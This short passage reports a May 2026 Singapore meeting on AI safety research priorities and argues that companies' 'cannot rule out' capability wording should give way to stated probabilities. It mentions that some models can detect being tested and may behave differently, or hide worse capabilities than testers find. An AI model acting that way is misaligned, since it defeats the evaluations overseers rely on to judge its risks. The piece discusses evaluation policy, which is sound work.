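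More than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded in their consensus document that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, partly because a model may be capable of worse behavior than testers find, and partly because some models can now detect that they are being tested and may behave differently. The participants also warned that waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a danger, while acting early can mean wasting effort on unnecessary or ineffective safeguards.

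This creates a problem for companies that apply safeguards whenever they "cannot rule out" a capability. If no test can rule it out, the phrase will soon apply to every advanced model and stop working as a warning. OpenAI has already used it at both of its danger levels for cyberattack, and customers could not tell from the wording how worried to be either time. A stated probability would be more informative, and people could check it later. A company that gave ten models a 10% chance each of being over a threshold would expect nine of them to be below it, and could say so in advance.
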